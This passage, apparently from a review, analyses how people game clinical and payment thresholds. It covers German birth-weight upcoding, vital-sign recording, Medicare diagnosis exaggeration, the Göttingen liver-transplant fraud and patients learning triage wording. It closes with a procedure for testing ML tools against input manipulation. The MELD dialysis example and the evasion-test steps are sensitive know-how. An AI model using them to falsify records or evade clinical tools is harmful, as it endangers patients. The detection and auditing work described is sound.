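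One remedy is to compare 23 and 24 with 25 and 26, so that each side contains one even number. The habit of recording even numbers can be stronger elsewhere. In *An observational study of monitoring of vital signs in children*, which covered Kenyan hospitals, about 79% of breathing rates and 77% of pulse rates were even.

Jackson and colleagues found that exactly 36.0 °C made up 15% of all temperature readings. They estimated that staff had wrongly entered it in 11.3% of cases, probably without taking a temperature. On the NEWS2 chart, 36.0 scores a point and 36.1 scores none, so anyone trying to keep the score down would have avoided 36.0. Staff probably made the false entries to save effort, not to influence the score, so the entries don't count as gaming, although a density test would detect them.

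Selection is another explanation, since not every reading is recorded. *Using intermittent pulse oximetry to guide neonatal oxygen therapy* reports that nurses' occasional readings overstated how long newborns spent below their target oxygen level and understated how long they spent above it. This may be because nurses look harder for low values.

Choosing which readings to repeat can greatly change the recorded values near a threshold. Suppose a patient's pulse is so close to the threshold that half of all readings would score a point. If a nurse repeats each scoring reading once and records the second result, 75% of the recorded values will not score, even though all of them are genuine. Repeating only the readings that would create more work is gaming, but it leaves the same records as repeating surprising readings, which is good practice.

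Treatment can also produce a real cluster of readings. O'Driscoll, Kirton and colleagues (2024) studied a British hospital that changed its standard target for oxygen saturation from 94–98% to 92–96%. When staff adjust oxygen to reach a target, patients' true readings tend to cluster within that range.

### Birth weights in Germany

Until 2003, German hospitals received a daily rate for looking after newborns. A new system then paid a flat amount per case, based partly on birth weight. The published fee schedule had jumps at eight weights. In 2010, a surviving baby recorded at 1,490 g brought in about €13,400 more than one recorded at 1,510 g. Nobody could easily disprove the lower figure afterwards, because newborns lose about a tenth of their weight in the first few days.

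Jürges and Köberlein (2015), in *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?*, examined about 10 million births from 1996 to 2010. For each threshold, they calculated what share of the births recorded within 25 g of it fell below it, before and after the change. Without rounding or manipulation, the share should be about half. At the 600 g threshold it was about 40% before 2003, because staff often rounded to exactly 600 g, which counts as above the threshold. After the change, the share reached 80–90% at 1,000, 1,250 and 1,500 g. In 2008, hospitals recorded 742 babies at 1,480–1,499 g and only 65 at 1,500–1,519 g, which gives a z of about 24.

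More accurate scales can't explain this. At 700, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,700 g, where payment didn't change, the share below each weight stayed at about 40% throughout. Hospitals receive no payment for newborn care when a baby is stillborn, and the recorded weights of stillborn babies also showed no jump in 2003. The shifting was concentrated where the money went. It was about 25 percentage points more common when a specialist in newborn care was present at the birth, and Jürges and Köberlein found no sign of it in counties without a specialist centre.

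However, some recorded birth weights had apparently been changed even before 2003, when payment didn't depend on weight. There was already a small surplus of babies recorded just below 1,000 and 1,500 g. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that hospitals wanted to report more very small babies, or better survival among them, in national quality surveys.

To estimate the scale, they fitted a smooth curve through the weights and counted the excess in the 30 g below each threshold.

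| Threshold | Extra payment for a survivor just below it, 2010 | Babies shifted, 2003–2010 | Estimated gain, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 g | €463 | 250 | 0.9 |
| 750 g | €16,080 | 665 | 6.8 |
| 875 g | €17,555 | 114 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 g | €11,910 | 1,941 | 20.8 |
| 1,250 g | €6,870 | 1,160 | 9.0 |
| 1,500 g | €13,357 | 3,908 | 45.7 |
| 2,000 g | €9,768 | 3,051 | 26.1 |
| 2,500 g | €2,972 | 1,044 | 3.2 |
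| **Total** | | **12,133** | **114.0** |

The total depends somewhat on the width of the band. A 10 g band gives 6,970 babies, bands of 20, 30 and 40 g each give about 12,000, and a 50 g band gives 15,086, partly because the wider band includes more rounded weights.

Money doesn't fully explain which thresholds hospitals used. In 2010, the largest extra payment was at 875 g, where hospitals shifted very few babies. Around 1,500 g there were a little over twice as many births as around 875 g, but about 34 times as many shifted babies. Jürges and Köberlein think 875 may be hard to remember, whereas 1,000 and 1,500 g are also the medical limits for "extremely low" and "very low" birth weight. Across the five thresholds from 1,000 g upwards, each extra €1,000 was associated with 5 to 6 percentage points more shifting. When the researchers compared each threshold with itself over time, the figure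 was only 1 to 2 points, and the evidence for it was weak.

#### Which babies staff chose

Jürges and Köberlein used hospital quality records from 2006 to 2011 to compare the health of babies on each side of the birth-weight thresholds. At the 750 g threshold, and at those of 1,500 g and above, babies recorded just over the threshold had spent about two to four days longer in the womb than those just under it. Staff therefore seem to have chosen the less mature babies, who usually need longer and more expensive care, to record as under the threshold.

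A hospital interested only in money would have no reason to choose babies this way, because a false weight raises the payment by the same amount for any baby who survives. Jürges and Köberlein suggest that doctors and midwives found it easier to falsify a weight when the standard payment looked too low for the care the baby would need. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern without asking the staff.

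The sickest babies show the opposite pattern. The Apgar score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, and a score below 4 five minutes after birth is critically low. At most thresholds up to 1,500 g, staff were less likely to shift the weights of babies with such a score. More than half of these babies died within a week, and hospitals received about €3,000 for a baby who died in the first four days, whatever the baby's weight. Babies who died in the first week were also less likely to have a shifted weight.

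Small hospitals could account for part of that difference, because they have higher death rates and no reason to falsify weights. When Jürges and Köberlein looked only at births with a specialist present, the difference shrank but didn't disappear.

#### Did a false weight change the baby's care?

Reif, Wichert and Wuppermann (2018), in *Is it good to be too light?*, studied all German hospital births from 2005 to 2011 and found that the quantity and quality of care didn't differ across the payment thresholds. The false birth weights therefore seem to have changed what hospitals billed without affecting how they treated the babies.

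Researchers often compare patients just above and just below a cut-off, assuming that chance decided who fell on which side. Jürges and Köberlein (2013), in *DRG upcoding in German neonatology*, warned that this method is invalid for German birth-weight categories after 2002, because staff had sorted the babies partly by health. Differences between the babies could hide a real effect on care.

Another threshold in the same payment system could harm patients more directly. For some babies, going from 120 to 121 hours on a ventilator added about €20,000 to the hospital's payment, and longer ventilation raises the risk of serious infection. Jürges and Köberlein had no data to test whether hospitals prolonged ventilation.

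One remedy they discuss is a payment that changes smoothly with birth weight. This would remove the large reward for crossing a line, but each gram taken off the recorded weight would still raise the payment slightly. It would also remove the jumps that made the manipulation visible, so a density test could no longer detect it.

### Vital signs near the scoring limits

Ward staff can save themselves work by recording a false reading, but they earn no payment for it. Pedersen, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *A critical assessment of early warning score records in 168,000 patients*, studied 2.8 million NEWS records that staff in Danish hospitals entered by hand in 2014. Pulse readings clustered just below 91 beats a minute, where a fast pulse starts to add points to the score. The researchers concluded that staff practice had influenced the values. Staff avoiding the threshold would produce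 this pattern, but so could staff rounding readings to 90.

The layout of the NEWS2 chart can help separate the two explanations, because a common recording habit lowers the score in some parts of the chart and raises it in others.

| Sign | Value that habit favours | Neighbouring value | Effect of the habit on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 90 (0 points) | 91 (1 point) | Lowers it |
| Breathing rate | 24 (2 points) | 25 (3 points) | Lowers it |
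| Oxygen saturation | 96% (0 points) | 95% (1 point) | Lowers it |
| Systolic blood pressure | 110 (1 point) | 111 (0 points) | Raises it |
| Temperature | 36.0 °C (1 point) | 36.1 °C (0 points) | Raises it |

Blood pressure is the most useful of these. If staff only round, readings should pile up at 110. If they are trying to keep scores down, too many readings should fall at 111 or just above, which rounding can't explain.

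Oxygen saturation is especially difficult to interpret because 96% is an even number, scores zero points and sits in the middle of the usual 94–98% target. Jackson and colleagues saw no clear preference for particular saturation values in the Oxford records, so those data don't support the idea that staff turn 95% into 96%. But they judged this from the overall distribution and didn't test the boundary between 95% and 96% separately.

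A better design compares readings that people typed with those a monitor stored automatically. In *Even number bias in pulse oximetry measurements in hospitals*, O'Driscoll, Bakerly and colleagues looked for even-number bias and boundary effects in 3.4 million automated and 7.6 million manual readings from Denmark and 0.9 million manual readings from the UK. If patients and devices are comparable, an excess at one value in the manual readings alone would point to the people entering them, while an excess in both would suggest treatment or the device. To separate even-number bias from boundary effects, analysts also need an even number with no scoring boundary beside it. On the NEWS2 chart, 92, 94 and 96 are each the lowest value in their band, so 98 would be the natural control.

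#### Correct readings, wrong totals

Staff can also get the total wrong without changing the readings. Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015), in *‘Errors’ and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, recalculated the scores for 16,795 sets of observations from 200 patients on an Oxford surgical ward. The ward used a local score that called for an alert at a total of 4, or when any single sign scored 3. Of the 1,554 sets that should have produced an alert, 515 (33%) had no alerting score on the chart. Of the other 15,241 sets, only 234 (1.5%) had an alerting score on the chart when they should not have.

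Habit could explain much of this imbalance, although it looks like evasion. Some nurses may just have carried on writing zeros. Staff made mistakes in 3% of complete sets within a run of zero scores, but in 55% of the first complete sets after such a run, when the patient no longer scored zero.

Others may have used their judgement. After a missed alert in a complete set of observations, the next set required no alert 73% of the time, compared with 46% after a correctly recorded alert. Clifton and colleagues think that staff recognised improvement which the score did not yet reflect. Alternatively, staff may have mostly missed borderline alerts, in patients who were more likely to drift back below the threshold anyway. The comparison doesn't account for how far each patient's score was above the threshold.

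Lowering a total because the patient looks well is still gaming. If software added up the points, staff could lower the total only by changing or omitting a reading.

### Ranking organisations by how much they exaggerate

Diagnosis codes often have no numerical threshold where values could pile up, so investigators need another way to detect gaming. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, uses a public formula to pay private insurers more for enrollees with more reported illness. An insurer can therefore earn more by reporting diagnoses that patients don't have. But a high rate of diagnoses isn't enough to show this, because the insurer may have sicker patients.

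Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, address this by giving each insurer a "gaming deterrence parameter", λ, which measures how strongly the cost of exaggerating puts it off. A low λ means that the insurer is more willing to exaggerate. In their model, each insurer chooses the rate of diagnoses it reports so as to maximise:

*payment for the reported rate − λ × cost of exaggerating above the true rate*

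In their example, payment rises one for one with the reported rate, and the cost of exaggerating is λ times the square of the exaggeration. The exaggeration that maximizes payment minus cost is then 1/(2λ).

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate of the diagnosis | 5% | 12% |
| Exaggeration | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest λ that fits the reported rate | 5 | 3.7 |
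| Rate it would report for A's patients | 10% | 6.7% |

The government sees only the reported rates, which make B look worse even though A exaggerates three times as much. Nobody can calculate λ without knowing the true rates. A's reported 10% could be entirely false, which would imply a λ of 5, or entirely accurate, which would imply an infinite λ. Chang and colleagues prove that the data give only a lower limit for λ, and ranking insurers by that limit would wrongly put B first.

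The insurers can still be ranked by λ. If two insurers had the same patients, the one reporting more diagnoses would have the lower λ. For every pair of insurers, the method therefore estimates what each would have reported for patients like the other's. It uses techniques from research on medical treatments, with the insurer as the treatment.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Insurers face the same payment rule and the same costs of exaggeration, apart from λ.
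- Each further diagnosis adds to the payment, but never more than the one before, while exaggeration becomes steadily more costly.
- The data include everything that affects both which insurer a patient has and which diagnoses get reported.
- Any type of patient could be enrolled with any of the insurers.
- The patients' other details are true, and gaming explains all the remaining differences between insurers.

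The last assumption is the hardest to accept. The patients' other details usually include earlier diagnoses, which the same insurer may have exaggerated. Its patients then look sicker on paper, which makes this year's exaggeration seem justified. An insurer whose doctors find real illness that others miss would wrongly appear to be gaming. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out differences in the quality of care. A ranking also puts some insurer at the top even if all of them are honest.

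The first test of the method used artificial data with 20 organisations, built so that the assumptions about patients held. When patients differed strongly between organisations, the top seven organisations on the best method's list included, on average, 86% of the five worst offenders. A standard method for detecting unusual records found 52%. The advantage disappeared when patients didn't differ between organisations.

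For the test on real data, Chang and colleagues ranked US states rather than insurers, because private insurers' claims weren't widely available. They used data on 37,893 people in the part of Medicare that pays doctors and hospitals directly, and compared diabetes diagnoses in 2019 after allowing for patients' backgrounds and their 2018 diagnoses.

Nobody knows the true ranking of the states, so the team checked its own ranking against 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of exaggerating more. But only one of the five had a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about five such results among 104 unrelated statistics. The ranking theorem is useful, but this case study provides almost no evidence that the method finds gaming in practice.

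### From a pattern to a person

In Germany, the timing and the unchanged control weights make it very likely that staff chose some weights for their effect on payment, but it is much harder to tell which ones. If births had split evenly around 1,500 g, about 404 of the 742 babies recorded just below it in 2008 would have belonged there anyway, and about 338 would have been moved there. The real number was probably higher, because some would have come from above 1,519 g. But even if two thirds of the 742 weights were false, accusing the staff behind a randomly chosen one would be wrong a third of the time.

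Testing a single hospital is also difficult. If Germany's most specialised newborn centres, of which there were about 220, had shared these births equally, each would have had fewer than four a year. A centre with four accurate records would have a 1 in 16 chance of all four falling below the threshold, so about 14 of the 220 centres would look suspicious by chance. Eight years of data would give about 30 births per centre, enough to expose heavy manipulation, but the birth records that Jürges and Köberlein used didn't identify hospitals. Even a clear result wouldn't show who wrote the false weights. That takes evidence about particular cases, such as the falsified liver-transplant data discussed in the next section.

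The German records also can't isolate the effect of publishing the thresholds, because the payment jumps and the published schedule were introduced together. Isolating it would require a comparison with hospitals that received the same payments without knowing the birth weights at which the payments changed. Few babies were shifted at 875 g, which suggests that publishing a threshold isn't enough to cause gaming if staff don't remember the number.

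In Germany, the estimated number of shifted babies rose from 562 in 2003 to 2,012 in 2010. Part of the early rise occurred because hospitals didn't have to join the new system until 2004, but the number kept growing afterwards. Staff may have needed time to learn the rule, or to become comfortable with breaking it. The basic theory of strategic classification, by contrast, assumes that everyone responds to a published rule at once.

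Publishing the thresholds also helped to expose the manipulation. Jürges and Köberlein knew from the fee schedule where to look, how much each false weight was worth and which other weights could serve as controls. If the thresholds had been secret, outsiders might still have noticed the shortage of babies recorded at 1,500 g, but they would have struggled to connect it with payment.

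## Case reports and field observation

Statistics could show that German hospitals had falsified birth weights, but not which staff had done it. Auditors and courts learned more about Germany's liver transplants because they could compare what a hospital had reported about a patient with that patient's file. The transplant score is a published formula that anyone can work out on a calculator. The other fieldwork in this section comes mostly from English general practice, where doctors, receptionists and fixed rules sort requests that patients send through online forms. None of these cases involves a machine-learning tool.

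### The German liver-transplant scandal

Eurotransplant, a foundation in the Netherlands, allocates donated organs in eight European countries. For each liver, it draws up a list of suitable patients. Those in immediate danger of death and those who need several organs come first, and the rest follow in order of their MELD (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) score. A score of 6 corresponds to a 1% risk of dying within three months, and the maximum of 40 to a 98% risk. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2017), noted that Eurotransplant had to follow this order strictly, even if it was certain that a patient lower down needed the liver more urgently.

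*A revealing scandal*, an anthropological study (Rehsmann, 2023), describes how the affair began with an anonymous phone call about the university hospital in Göttingen. The German Medical Association's audit commission then found falsified records in 75% of the Göttingen cases it examined. Some records listed dialysis that never took place. Other patients had tumours outside the permitted limits or had not abstained from alcohol for the required six months. The affair became public in the summer of 2012.

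Blood tests not used in the score may have helped to reveal the extent of the manipulation. New Matilda's *German Organ Racket Busted* reported that investigators noticed normal levels of urea, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, in many patients who supposedly had kidney disease. This detail comes from a single news report, but the reasoning is sound because someone who falsifies one entry often leaves related entries unchanged.

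### The value of one false answer

The MELD formula then in use was:

*MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Bilirubin is a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. Bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre. Any value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0.

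Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, so a patient with failed kidneys can have a misleadingly low reading. The rules corrected for this by setting creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who had received dialysis twice in the week before the test. A false report of dialysis therefore replaced a true laboratory value with the highest one possible.

| Part of the score | True record | With a false report of dialysis |
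|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin, 3.0 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| INR, 1.8 | 6.58 | 6.58 |
| Creatinine | 1.74 (measured value of 1.2) | 13.27 (set to 4.0) |
| Constant | 6.43 | 6.43 |
| **MELD, rounded** | **19** | **30** |

A doctor would have had to report a bilirubin of about 63 instead of 3, or an INR of 5.0 instead of 1.8, to gain as much from one of the other inputs. Either value would look odd beside the patient's earlier results, and the laboratory would have a record of the true one. Doctors reported dialysis themselves, so they could give a false "yes" with little effort and without changing any laboratory figures.

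The false report also added the most points for patients with healthy kidneys. A patient with a creatinine of 1.0 or less gained 13 points, while one with a creatinine of 3.0 gained fewer than 3.

*Experience Since MELD Implementation*, a review of the allocation system, gives a mean score of 34 for standard allocation in Germany in September 2010. A patient with a score of 19 had little prospect of reaching the top of the waiting list, while a patient with 30 was within range but not guaranteed a liver. The score mattered less for the about 35% of livers that went through a faster procedure, usually after several refusals, in which hospitals chose the recipient themselves.

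MELD, like the sepsis watch list at NewYork-Presbyterian, ranks patients and has no fixed decision threshold. A surgeon in Göttingen couldn't know the exact score required, but didn't need to, because one answer added 11 points. Ranking therefore protects better against small, precise changes than against large ones.

The fraud would have been hard to detect with a density test. The rule sets creatinine to exactly 4.0 for every dialysis patient, so the false reports would have added to a cluster of genuine patients at that value.

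### Proven falsehoods and an acquittal

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter in eleven cases and with bodily harm resulting in death in three. The trial court acquitted him in 2015. Prosecutors appealed the acquittal on eight of the attempted manslaughter charges, and the BGH upheld it in 2017.

The surgeon was acquitted even though the trial court found that, in six of the eight cases, he had caused false reports of dialysis to go to Eurotransplant. In the other two, he had put patients on the waiting list who hadn't abstained from alcohol for the required six months. The BGH held that breaking the Medical Association's guidelines was not in itself attempted killing, and that the strict six-month rule had no adequate medical justification.

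To convict him over the false dialysis reports, the court had to find intent, meaning that he had accepted the death of a passed-over patient who would almost certainly have lived longer with that liver. He said patients with high scores received more liver offers than they needed, so he had trusted that anyone he pushed down the list would soon get another. The trial court believed him, and the BGH found no legal error in that.

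German lawyers disagreed about whether submitting false allocation data could count as attempted killing. Böse, in *Zum versuchten Totschlag durch Manipulation der Zuteilung von Spenderorganen*, comments on a 2013 decision by an appeal court in Braunschweig that it could. Verrel, a criminal-law professor, reviews the cases in *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin* (2020). He calls the BGH's confirmation of the surgeon's acquittal far from convincing and thinks the outcome sent the wrong signal to doctors. The surgeon won €1.2 million in damages in 2019, according to DW's *Doctor acquitted in transplant scandal gets €1 million* (2019). He had spent 11 months in custody and lost a well-paid job abroad.

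The case shows how hard it is to prove harm when somebody games a ranking. The patient who benefits can be identified from the records, but the patient who loses may be next on the list or further down. That patient may also die even with a transplant, or survive without that particular liver.

The doctors' motives are also unclear. The trial court found no sign that the surgeon had taken improper payments from patients or third parties, or that a wish to build his reputation was his main motive. Rehsmann did fieldwork at another hospital, where the commission judged 32% of the examined cases to be manipulated. The hospital's transplant director blamed vanity, saying that surgeons compared how many operations they had done, not how many patients had survived. He also said that the hospital's board had wanted more transplants. The clinic's liver transplants rose from 47 a year to 85 in the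 year the fraud came out. The director's account is plausible, but he was explaining other people's conduct after investigators had suspended and then cleared him.

### What auditors found elsewhere

Until 2012, the audit commission checked individual cases only when it had grounds for suspicion. It then began inspecting every German transplant programme every three years. Inspectors drew a sample of transplants and compared the data sent to Eurotransplant with the original patient files.

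Verrel, who took part in many of these inspections, reports results for 61 liver, heart and lung programmes and 2,153 transplants, mostly from before the scandal. The commission found what it considered systematic violations in 14 programmes (23%) and in nearly 19% of transplants. It looked for deliberate breaches and tried to set aside slips such as two swapped digits.

Each organ had its own weak inputs:

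- **Livers:** false reports of dialysis, misreported tumours and breaches of the alcohol rule.
- **Hearts:** incorrect doses and durations of the drugs that support a failing heart, which helped to qualify patients for "high urgency" status.
- **Lungs:** incorrect oxygen requirements, and misleading blood-gas and walking tests. Some hospitals had blacked out or altered original documents.

One heart centre gave the drugs at intervals that exactly matched the deadlines for renewing high-urgency status. The centre said it used intervals because continuous treatment was out of date, but the match is good evidence that somebody timed the treatment to fit the rule. The inspectors could recognise this only because they knew the deadlines.

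The 19% figure somewhat overstates gaming. It includes breaches of the alcohol rule, which the BGH later criticised and the Medical Association has since softened with exceptions. In other cases, the commission applied limits that appeared only in Eurotransplant's manual, or relied on what it regarded as standard testing practice.

Some of the conduct also falls outside gaming as defined here. Liver specialists told Rehsmann that delaying treatment for failing kidneys could be in a patient's interest, because kidney failure raises the chance of a transplant. The resulting high creatinine level is a true reading from a sicker patient. Similarly, a lung patient tested without their usual oxygen has a real drop in blood oxygen. Using blood from a vein when the rules expect blood from an artery, however, is clearly gaming, because only the measurement changes.

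### Reforms and the Leipzig laboratory

Germany made it a crime to falsify the patient data used to allocate organs. A committee that included doctors not involved in the patient's care replaced the single doctor who had decided whether to put a patient on the waiting list. The Medical Association also set up an office to receive reports of wrongdoing.

The commission found no systematic violations in transplants from 2016 to 2018. Verrel credits the inspections, and the timing supports this explanation. But the criminal law and the committees changed at about the same time, and the clearer guidelines also removed some grounds for dispute. Prosecution probably contributed little, since Verrel found that the audits had led to hardly any criminal consequences.

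Inspectors found serious violations for 2010 and 2011 at four liver centres, including the university hospital in Leipzig, according to DRZE's *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*. In November 2012, the Leipzig hospital made its laboratory responsible for calculating and checking MELD scores. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* (Hunold, Berg and colleagues, 2021) describes the first 7,270 requests. Doctors still stated whether a patient was on dialysis, but laboratory staff compared the answer with the patient's other results, and the transplant office checked the dialysis records before sending anything to Eurotransplant.

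The laboratory corrected 30 answers from "dialysis" to "no dialysis" and only four in the other direction. Eight of the 30 patients had received dialysis, but not enough to meet the rule. The median score of the 30 fell from 33.0 to 22.5, about the same drop as in the worked example.

Honest mistakes would produce roughly that imbalance, because far more requests were for patients who weren't on dialysis. There were about 6,700 of those requests, and 30 had wrong answers, an error rate of about 0.4%. Of the roughly 560 requests for patients on dialysis, four had wrong answers, or about 0.7%. Hunold and colleagues say they identified no deliberate misreporting, but they were assessing their own hospital, and a laboratory can detect an inconsistent answer much more easily than a dishonest one. The correction matters to the next patient on the list whether or not the error was deliberate.

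Some blood-thinning drugs raise the INR and therefore the score, and the check can miss them. The laboratory excluded 24 requests because of such drugs, but Hunold and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule them out from laboratory results alone when the INR had changed only slightly.

The scandal may have caused more deaths through lost trust than through misallocated livers, although nobody has established either number. DRZE reports that Germany had 459 deceased organ donors in the first half of 2013, compared with 548 to 667 in the same period of earlier years. It notes that people attribute the decline to the scandal, but the figures alone can't prove this.

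### Learning to write to a triage doctor

Unlike the German doctors, who manipulated a formula they could read, patients in English general practice have to work out what counts. In *Choreographing Triage*, Brenman, Spitters and colleagues (2026) studied how three practices decide who gets an appointment, how soon, and whether by phone or in person. The team spent about 600 hours observing between 2022 and 2024, with two to five researchers at a time watching staff work. They also followed individual requests through the system and interviewed staff and patients.

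The practices used two kinds of online form. One asked fixed questions, and certain answers set off automatic "red flags" that could send a patient to a hospital emergency department before anyone at the practice saw the request. The other let patients describe the problem in their own words and passed the text to a doctor. One practice switched from the questionnaire to free text during the study because patients and staff were tired of the many questions. Some staff worried that, without the red flags, people would write to the practice when they should have gone to hospital.

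The busiest free-text system could receive more than 300 requests in a day. One doctor working ten hours would have about two minutes for each, so the wording of a message could matter a great deal. Patients told the researchers that they had learned which terms and kinds of photograph would get them an urgent or face-to-face appointment. One patient ignored the questions and filled every box with the same demand to see someone.

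Doctors learned to discount such messages. When one patient sent a graphic description of vomiting blood, a triage doctor took it as a test of whether the practice would call back. Brenman and colleagues don't report whether the patient was really bleeding. If the patient was, discounting the message could have been dangerous.

Honest patients can lose out when others report symptoms they don't have. In an invented example, 20 messages a week mention a frightening symptom and 15 are accurate. If another 15 people without the symptom learn to mention it, the share of accurate messages falls from 75% to 43%. A doctor who then needs more convincing has in effect raised the threshold for everyone, including the 15 patients who have the symptom. The doctor may not notice doing this, unlike a designer who raises a numerical threshold.

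This is the best field evidence here that patients adapt what they say to a triage system, but the wording they learned was aimed at human readers, not at the red flags or any model. Some of it was probably true, since a patient who calls their case complex may have a complex case. The study also can't show how common the practice was, and its three sites were better staffed and more used to digital tools than many others.

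### When patients can't see the rule

Opacity seems to have encouraged some of this behaviour. Patients told Brenman and colleagues that they felt unable to navigate the system and had to improvise. One older woman used several phone lines to avoid the online form, where, she said, somebody "tells you whether you're worth it". After a decision, patients could reply through the same channel only if the doctor allowed it. Staff restricted replies for safety, because they might miss messages in an open conversation, but this meant that patients had to make their whole case in the first message.

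Some rules existed only in a doctor's head, so patients could not have found them on a website. For a patient who contacted the practice about twice a week, one triage doctor deliberately skipped the next available slot and booked a later one so that the patient would learn to manage more by herself.

In theory, patients with only a vague idea of a threshold can be put off gaming it when each change takes some effort. Using a stronger phrase in an online form takes almost no effort, so it can be worth trying even when the patient has little idea whether it will work. The fieldwork fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because Brenman and colleagues had no comparable practice with fully published rules.

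Patients who could speak to someone had less need to find the right words. When a man at one front desk objected to a telephone appointment, a receptionist arranged for the doctor to see him in person that day. He influenced the decision openly, so this was advocacy and not gaming. But it took time and confidence, and staff worried that too many exceptions would be unfair to everyone else.

*People's experiences of using eConsult in Bristol*, a report by the patient watchdog Healthwatch Bristol, comes closer to describing evasion of an automatic rule. It draws on comments from 26 people about an online form that many English practices use. Some said that certain answers had made the form treat their problem as an emergency when it wasn't one, so they started again and tried other answers until they could submit it.

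In computer-security terms, these patients ran a small black-box search. The comments don't contain enough information to show whether they evaded the rule. People also complained that they had to choose options that were only "close enough" to their condition, so the second set of answers may have been more accurate than the first. But a patient who wrongly thinks that chest pain is harmless could restart the form in the same way. The developer could distinguish these cases only by keeping the abandoned answers and asking a clinician to review them.

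Some of the 26 also said that other people call problems urgent to get an appointment. Their comments are evidence that some patients suspect this happens, but they don't measure how often it does.

### Symptoms and weights reported from home

Tools that rely on what people report from home offer similar opportunities. In *From ether to ethernet*, Kelshiker, Chhatwal and colleagues (2024) describe a London scheme in which patients waiting for heart procedures complete a symptom questionnaire every week. Fixed rules, not a learned model, grade the answers. Nurses review the 71% of responses that the rules flag and pass about a third of those, or roughly a quarter of all responses, to heart specialists because the patient has got worse since the previous week.

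Kelshiker and colleagues ask whether patients, families or doctors might learn which symptoms bring faster treatment and share them on social media. They report no case of this but recommend looking for implausible answers. The scheme has two partial safeguards. A patient who reported the worst symptoms every week would soon stop showing deterioration, and a specialist makes the final decision using scans and other evidence as well as the questionnaire.

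An online pharmacy has fewer safeguards if it prescribes weight-loss drugs to anyone above a published body-mass index and relies on customers to report their own height and weight. Body-mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. If the threshold is 30, a customer who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 84 kg has an index of 29.1 and doesn't qualify. Overstating their weight by 3 kg would raise it to 30.1. A photograph would do little to expose such a small difference, even if it was recent and showed the right person.

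This is an argument about incentives, not a reported case. A regulator could measure the problem by comparing customers' stated weights with their medical records or by weighing a sample of customers in person. A density test on the stated weights would take less work and could come first, but its results would be harder to interpret because many people round their weight and some don't know what they weigh.

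### Why missing reports prove little

To confirm that someone gamed a machine-learning tool through its published threshold, an investigator would have to show that the person knew the threshold, entered a false value because of it, and thereby changed the tool's output. The German and English cases don't provide this evidence. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no cutting-edge attacks in health care in 2019, but a lack of reports is weak evidence in either direction.

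It took an anonymous call to expose the transplant fraud at Göttingen, and routine inspections to expose it at the other programmes. In 2011, people could have learned very little about what was happening in the files from a count of publicly known cases.

Successful evasion would be even harder to discover. A falsified transplant score leads to an operation and leaves documents that auditors can compare, but if a false entry stops a sepsis alert, the log contains no alert. When the patient gets worse, staff may blame the disease, a measurement error or a poor model. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would need the original inputs, the version of the model and the threshold in use at the time. A hospital that has since updated the tool may no longer have all three.

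Nobody can estimate how often people game clinical machine-learning tools from an absence of reports, because nobody knows what share of incidents becomes public. If each incident had a 1% chance of becoming public, 100 independent incidents would still produce no reports 37% of the time. If the chance were 5%, that would happen about 0.6% of the time.

The clean German audits for 2016 to 2018 are much better evidence, because inspectors visited the hospitals and compared the submitted data with the original files.

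## Testing for manipulation before and during use

The German inspectors could compare submitted data with patient files only after the transplants. A developer or hospital can look for weaknesses earlier by falsifying stored records and seeing whether a tool's output changes. The studies below used machine-learning models in research settings, and the papers on red-teaming concern language models in general. None of them tested a tool that was making decisions about patients.

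### What held-out accuracy leaves out

Developers usually measure accuracy on patients whose records they kept out of the training data. Those records usually date from before the tool was in use, so nobody had a reason to tailor them to its threshold. The result shows how well the tool works when nobody is trying to game it.

In the earlier example of a treatment score, a threshold of 15 gets every decision right if the records show patients' true scores. Suppose 20 of 100 held-out patients have true scores from 12 to 14. Accuracy on the held-out records is 100%, but it falls to 80% once those 20 patients learn the rule and inflate their scores past the threshold. Testing on more records with true scores would still give 100%.

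Real models can have the same kind of hidden weakness. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) describes three models that classify cell samples from breast lumps. On unaltered data, each ranked a random cancerous sample above a random benign one more than 99% of the time. A small calculated change to the inputs almost completely reversed one model's ranking, reduced another's to about chance, and had no effect on the third. Held-out accuracy would have shown almost no difference between them.

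### A test built around the threshold

The procedure below combines methods from security research and is not an established standard. It measures evasion, and the budget is the total resources the attacker can use for manipulation.

1. Fix what the attacker knows: the inputs, the formula, the threshold, and how many times they can try an entry and see the result.
2. List which inputs the attacker can change and by how much. A nurse might shift a breathing rate by a few breaths but be unable to touch a laboratory result.
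3. Take cases that should escalate and do escalate when the record is honest. Count the cases that the tool misses anyway separately, since those are ordinary errors.
4. For each case, find the cheapest plausible change that stops the escalation.
5. Report the share of cases evaded at each budget.
6. Run the test with and without knowledge of the threshold, keeping everything else the same.

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that limiting what an attack can change kept the altered records logically consistent and added little computing time. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes an attack called CaFA, which looks for changes that take little effort and then adjusts the record to obey rules extracted from the database. The researchers left CaFA out of their tests because their data had too many rules for it to handle. Hospital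 records could pose the same problem, so clinicians may have to write a shorter list of rules by hand.

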